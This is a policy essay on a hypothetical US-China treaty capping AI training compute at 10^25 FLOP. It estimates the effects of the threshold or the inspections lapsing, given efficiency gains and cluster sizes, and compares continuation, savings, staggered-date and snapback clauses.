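Neither treaty draft considers using an end date to force a revision. The best arguments for doing so come from other fields. Koremenos found that governments are more willing to accept uncertain terms if they know they can renegotiate them, and Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks. Both arguments seem to apply here, since Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous and describe many of their numbers as guesses. A government might reasonably hesitate to accept a guess permanently. Scher and colleagues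 would instead start with a low limit and let the technical body adjust it, because they think a limit that turned out to be too high could be catastrophic.

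## What would happen if a treaty's compute threshold expired

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty on AI training that takes effect on 1 January 2028. Article 1 forbids both countries to carry out or allow any training run above "the threshold". Article 2 sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP until 31 December 2032. Article 3 provides for inspections of large data centres and a register of AI chips. A new threshold needs the consent of both governments, and on the last day of 2032 they still haven't agreed on one.

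The treaty is hypothetical, and the real drafts set no end date for their thresholds. But we can use simple arithmetic to make a rough estimate of how much training an expiry would allow.

### Three things that could lapse

If the end date applied to the whole treaty, the ban, the compute threshold and the inspections would all end on that date, and both governments would agree on what the law was. Either country could then train a model of any size, and neither would have a right to inspect the other's data centres.

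As the treaty is written, only the threshold's number expires. Article 1 would still forbid training above a threshold that no longer has a value. This could mean that all training is forbidden, because any run exceeds a limit of zero, or that none is, because there is no limit to exceed. Or 10²⁵ might still apply as the last number the parties agreed on.

The Vienna Convention calls for interpretation in good faith, based on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. Reading Article 1 as a total ban would prohibit even a student's homework exercise, which the parties can hardly have meant. Keeping the 10²⁵ threshold would suit the treaty's purpose but make the end date in Article 2 pointless. The strongest reading is probably that Article 1 forbids nothing until the parties set a new number, since they chose to give the old one an end date. But the ban would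 then have no effect in the meantime, so a government that disagreed with this reading would have a credible case.

A court would probably never decide the matter. Each government would follow its own reading, as governments do with Resolution 2231 on Iran. If an American company started a large training run in January 2033, the United States would call it lawful, while China might call it a breach and retaliate. If the whole treaty had ended, China could resent the run but not claim a breach. The drafters could prevent this dispute by adding a sentence to Article 2 that states what applies when no threshold is in force.

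Suppose instead that the threshold stays in force but the inspectors' mandate expires. Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would remain illegal, but nobody could check properly. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't easily show whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Monitoring under the MIRI draft starts with this distinction, and Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have constant physical access to the chips at first. An operator with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days and hide the run in a month of ordinary service. A training ban without inspectors would therefore depend on trust far more than a limit on missile silos does.

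The limit might remain in national law after it expired in the treaty, because both countries would need domestic rules to bind their companies. If the American statute itself named 10²⁵ FLOP, that limit would stay in force until Congress changed it, but if the statute referred to "the threshold in force under Article 2", the limit would expire with the treaty's. If American law fixed the number and Chinese law referred to the treaty, the expiry would free only Chinese companies, and American ones would soon ask Congress for the same freedom. The EU's AI Act uses the same number but would not stop anyone from training.

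### How fast the number ages

If better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, after *t* years a training run at the limit can produce abilities that would have required *g*ᵗ times as much compute on the treaty's first day.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Value of a run at the limit after two years | Value after five years | Limit that would hold ability steady after five years |
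|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 times | 32 times | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Threefold | 9 times | 243 times | 4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Sixfold | 36 times | 7,776 times | 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Tenfold | 100 times | 100,000 times | 10²⁰ FLOP |

If efficiency tripled every year, a hundred H100s could reach the reduced limit of 4 × 10²² FLOP in twelve days. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak speed. If efficiency rose tenfold every year, the limit would be lower still, and inspectors could not enforce it because a single H100 could reach it in three days.

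Published estimates span the table's whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a statistical analysis of models' test scores, finds about sixfold, or ninefold among the models with the most efficient training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about threefold, but its estimate is based on the cost of running models, not training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so each estimate rests on limited data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

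A treaty limit might become outdated more slowly than most of these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to two changes that save more compute in larger runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from using the same few ideas in ever larger runs. A cap at 10²⁵ FLOP would stop that growth in compute, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that without it, the improvement would have looked much smaller.

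Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slower gains. They trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced it by a factor of about 44 in six years, or by slightly less than half each year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the treaty's limit. They also left out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.

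On the other hand, a cap would give companies a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays a warning from the AI company Anthropic that if pretraining, the first stage of training, were limited, companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and use the waiting time to find better ways to train. The invented treaty counts both pretraining and reinforcement learning towards its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but unlike the MIRI draft, it doesn't restrict research into better methods.

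AI systems also do a growing share of that research themselves. Anthropic says it may soon meet its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. If two years of efficiency gains came in one, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit would have about 59,000 times the effective compute of the original.

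*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives figures for the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

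OpenAI may also have used more compute, so this doesn't mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) suggests that two years of ordinary research produced results all at once, and that OpenAI then scaled up on compute it already had. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

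The unevenness of progress matters as much to a treaty as its speed. Mowshowitz reads the data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. Negotiators who had relied on those years of little change to set a threshold for the next five years would have set it badly.

As a compute threshold ages, extending it unchanged, the easiest kind of renewal, also becomes less useful. The United States and Russia extended New START in two weeks because they kept its existing terms. The United States and China could extend a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold just as quickly, but it would no longer prevent what it was meant to prevent. To restore its original effect, they would have to negotiate a lower threshold, and each side's experts could cite a different estimate of how low it should be.

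### Would a different measure age better?

Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Better pretraining methods would not loosen a limit on loss, because loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the effort put into it.

Improvements in reinforcement learning would still loosen a cap on pretraining loss. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among models anyone can download, those with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best ones overall. If this held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of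 progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss is also difficult to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look lower. Measuring loss per character could correct for this. Verifying loss would be a bigger problem for a treaty. Inspectors can estimate FLOP from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but to measure loss they would have to test each country's unreleased models.

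### What a gap allows

A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. It would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit, in about 29 days.

The largest sites of 2026 are much bigger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, name Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre and estimate that Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent as much capacity. The table uses round figures of a million H100s for the largest American site and 70,000 for the Chinese one. It applies the lengths of two earlier gaps, the 43 days of the cyber law's first lapse and the 14 months after START I expired.

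| | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s | 70,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 4 days |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 41 days |
| Training possible in 43 days | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Training possible in 14 months | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Even the smallest of these clusters could exceed the limit tenfold in a 43-day gap. In practice, a company would lose some time to failures and might not want to use the whole site for one model. gw puts the largest runs at three to four months. But companies would know the end date five years ahead, so they could have the data, software and chips ready for 1 January.

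The clusters would probably be even larger by the end of the treaty's term. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. After five more years at that rate, a gap of the same length would allow almost 400 times as much computation. A cap on training might slow the growth, although companies would still buy chips to run their models.

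Each country could load stored warheads onto bombers in days or weeks and onto submarines over many months, but deploying all of them would at most roughly double its deployed arsenal. A company with 100,000 H100s could train a model with 15 times the permitted compute in 43 days, or 150 times in 14 months. A model trained with 15 times the compute isn't 15 times as capable, and nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. Still, a gap in treaty limits that would hardly matter for nuclear forces could be long enough for AI developers to go well beyond anything the treaty had permitted.

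A lapse in a compute threshold would also be harder to undo than a lapse in New START's limits. If New START's limits came back, crews could remove the extra warheads and inspectors could check the missiles. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy in minutes and hide on a few disks. A new ban on training would not by itself stop anyone from using models that already existed. The MIRI draft, for instance, deliberately leaves existing models in use. There would also be an argument about whether companies could finish training runs already under way when the limit returned.

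A model trained during the gap could also weaken the limit afterwards, because developers could distil it into a smaller one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled language model that kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute. Three percent of 1.5 × 10²⁶ is 4.5 × 10²⁴, less than half the treaty's limit. DistilBERT is old and small, so the ratio may not hold for today's models. If it does, a company could distil a model trained in a 43-day gap into a legal one that is nearly as good.

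If monitoring stopped too, inspectors would lose track of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if governments track every new chip, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement begins. After a gap, they would have to search again. At Emberson's growth rate, the world's computing capacity would quadruple during a 14-month gap, so three-quarters of it would be new and untracked. After a 43-day gap, about 13 percent would be untracked.

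### Who would gain from the lapse?

The country with the most computing power would gain most at first. While the treaty is in force, the United States and China must both stop at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the United States cannot use its larger clusters to train larger models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would give up America's lead. On the day the threshold expired, an American company could start a training run about 14 times as large as one a Chinese company could finish at Horinger in the same time. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's chips will provide about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia's, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

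This lead might not last, because a follower can copy published methods, hire people who know them, or train on the leader's outputs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. If that requirement fell 60-fold a year, a country with one-fourteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's model after about eight months. It would take about 14 months at tenfold a year and almost two and a half years at threefold. Scher and colleagues similarly guess that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The American advantage would then be short, unless the leading company used its new model to speed up development of its next one.

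China would seem to have more reason than the United States to renew the treaty, because equal limits cancel the American advantage in chips. But if Beijing expected its own chips to improve quickly, or thought that American export controls would end with the treaty, it might also welcome a lapse. Both governments could then let the threshold expire, each believing that it would gain the advantage.

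If large training runs are as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, neither country, not even the leader, would gain from the limit expiring, because an uncontrollable model built by either would put both at risk. By 2033, a government's view of this danger might matter more to its decision on renewal than the number of chips it had. A government that signed because it feared superintelligence has a strong reason to renew, while one that signed mainly to slow its rival will first check whether the rival is still close behind.

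### Keeping the number in force

The most direct way to prevent a gap is a continuation clause. It would keep the 10²⁵ threshold in force after 2032 until the parties replaced it or one party gave twelve months' notice, so no company could start a larger run on 1 January 2033.

But the old threshold would allow increasingly capable models as time passed. As with the MIRI draft's threshold, a government that wanted more capable models could get them by refusing to lower the limit, so only the government that wanted a stricter limit would feel pressure to make concessions.

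The drafters could correct this by making the number fall if the parties didn't agree on a new one. It might drop to a third of its value each year, so that the limit would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2033 and 10²⁴ in 2034. The side that wanted larger runs would then have to negotiate. But the parties would have to agree in advance on how fast to lower the limit, and estimates of how fast efficiency improves range too widely to settle that. If efficiency improved more slowly than they had assumed, the falling limit would ban models that had been acceptable in 2028. The United States, with the most idle chips, would then be tempted to give notice of withdrawal. After a few years, the limit might also be too low to enforce. The drafters could stop the decline at some floor, but once the limit reached it, further efficiency gains would make the limit outdated again.

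### Keeping the inspectors

A savings clause could keep the inspections and the chip register going for, say, two years after the threshold expired. Two years would have covered the gap between START I and New START. The clause would also have to guarantee the inspectors' budget and appointments.

The inspectors could not stop a large run, but each government would know when the other had started one, so it would not have to assume the worst, as the United States and Russia may now do about each other's warheads. The register would stay complete, so a new limit could be enforceable from its first day. The parties would have to write continued inspections into the treaty at the start, because by December 2032 a government that planned a large run would have little reason to admit inspectors. Russia refused to let START's inspectors stay in 2009.

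The same clause could require both countries to declare every model they trained above 10²⁵ FLOP during the gap, and to stop using those models once a new limit took effect. A company would hesitate to spend billions on a model that it might soon have to shut down. The company could hide a copy, but it would need many chips to offer the model to millions of users, and inspectors would be watching those chips.

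Continuing inspections and reports after the limit expired would probably reduce the pressure to negotiate by less than a continuation clause would, because the limit itself would be gone. Some pressure would still be lost, because fear of what a rival is doing in secret is one reason to return to negotiations, and inspections would reduce that fear. A country that was ahead might also see the reports as proof that it could safely wait. Companies would object that foreign inspectors might learn their methods even though there was no longer any limit to verify.

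### Choosing the dates

The drafters could set a different duration for each part of the treaty. The compute threshold might last two years and the inspections ten, while the ban itself had no end date. If efficiency tripled each year, a training run at the threshold would be equivalent to at most 9 times the original compute before the parties had to reconsider, instead of 243 times after five years. Monitoring should always outlast the threshold, as it was meant to outlast the enrichment limits under the Iran deal.

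Two-year terms would mean five negotiations in a decade instead of two, and either government could block a new threshold in any of them. The treaty would also have to let the two governments set each threshold without ratification. Separate expiry dates for the threshold and the inspections would also make trades harder. If one side mainly wanted inspections and the other mainly wanted a higher threshold, they could trade one for the other in a single negotiation. Once the inspections were secure for ten years, the side that wanted them would have less reason to compromise on the threshold.

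The hypothetical threshold expires on 31 December 2032, between an American presidential election and the inauguration. An outgoing president might have no authority left to make a deal, and a new one would take office almost three weeks too late. New START's first deadline fell sixteen days after an inauguration, which left Joe Biden just enough time to extend it. A date in the middle of a presidential term would be safer.

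A required conference, perhaps in June 2031, would give the parties eighteen months to agree and ratify. Ratification alone took ten months for the treaty that followed START I. Unlike a continuation clause, a conference would leave almost all the pressure of the deadline in place. It would not help if one side preferred no limit, as when Japan attended the 1935 naval conference and then walked out. A government that expected the talks to fail would also have more time to prepare for a race.

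Any threshold the conference chose in June 2031 would be out of date before it took effect. Over eighteen months, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5 if it tripled each year, and by a factor of 32 if it rose tenfold each year. The conference could instead agree on the level of ability it wanted to prevent and on how to estimate efficiency. A technical body would then calculate the threshold a few weeks before the old one expired. Each government would have to accept a figure it had not yet seen, so both governments would fight hard over the method and over who sat on the body.

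### Bringing the limit back by vote

The drafters could also copy the snapback procedure that the UN Security Council used for Iran. After the 10²⁵ limit lapsed, either government could notify the other that it wanted the limit restored. The limit would apply again after 30 days unless both governments voted to keep it lifted. Since the government that gave notice could block that vote, either country could always restore the limit on its own.

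A wait of 30 days would be far too long, because a company with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP before the limit returned, and one with a million could reach 10²⁷. The notice would also give companies a reason to start training at once. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply from the moment of the notice, and the vote would decide only whether to lift it again. The procedure would still do nothing about models trained before the notice.

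A procedure that let either government restore the limit on 1 January 2033 would nearly abolish the expiry clause, because the limit would stay lifted only as long as both governments wanted it lifted. The government that was content with 10²⁵ would then have little reason to compromise, and the limit would grow more outdated, as it would under a continuation clause. The country with more chips might foresee this and refuse to sign, or it might withdraw from the treaty.

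The drafters could make the procedure more acceptable by giving it an end date, such as two years after the lapse. But a government about to lose such a power may use it even if it would rather keep negotiating, as the Europeans found with Iran in 2025. In this treaty, a snapback in late 2034 would restore a limit chosen seven years earlier, when a training run of that size might have been worth a thousandth as much or less.
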